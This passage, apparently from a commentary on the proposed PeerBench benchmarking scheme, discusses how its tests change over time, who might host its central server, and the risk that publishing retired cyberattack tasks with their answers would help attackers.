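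In the example, nobody would vote on a replacement and C would get no formal notice. Harder tasks would arrive one by one, and whether C's model crossed the threshold could depend on which tests were active that week. Reviewers could slow the change by giving the new tasks low ratings. The central server's operator could do more, because it manages the tests and can act against misconduct. Wohnig and colleagues suggest the National Institute of Standards and Technology or MLCommons as the host, which would again raise the question of who controls the reviser.

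The strongest objection to PeerBench concerns publishing retired tests. This is an excellent way to expose biased mathematics questions, but publishing difficult cyberattack tasks with successful answers would show attackers how to carry them out. PeerBench therefore suits ordinary rankings better than tests of dangerous capabilities.
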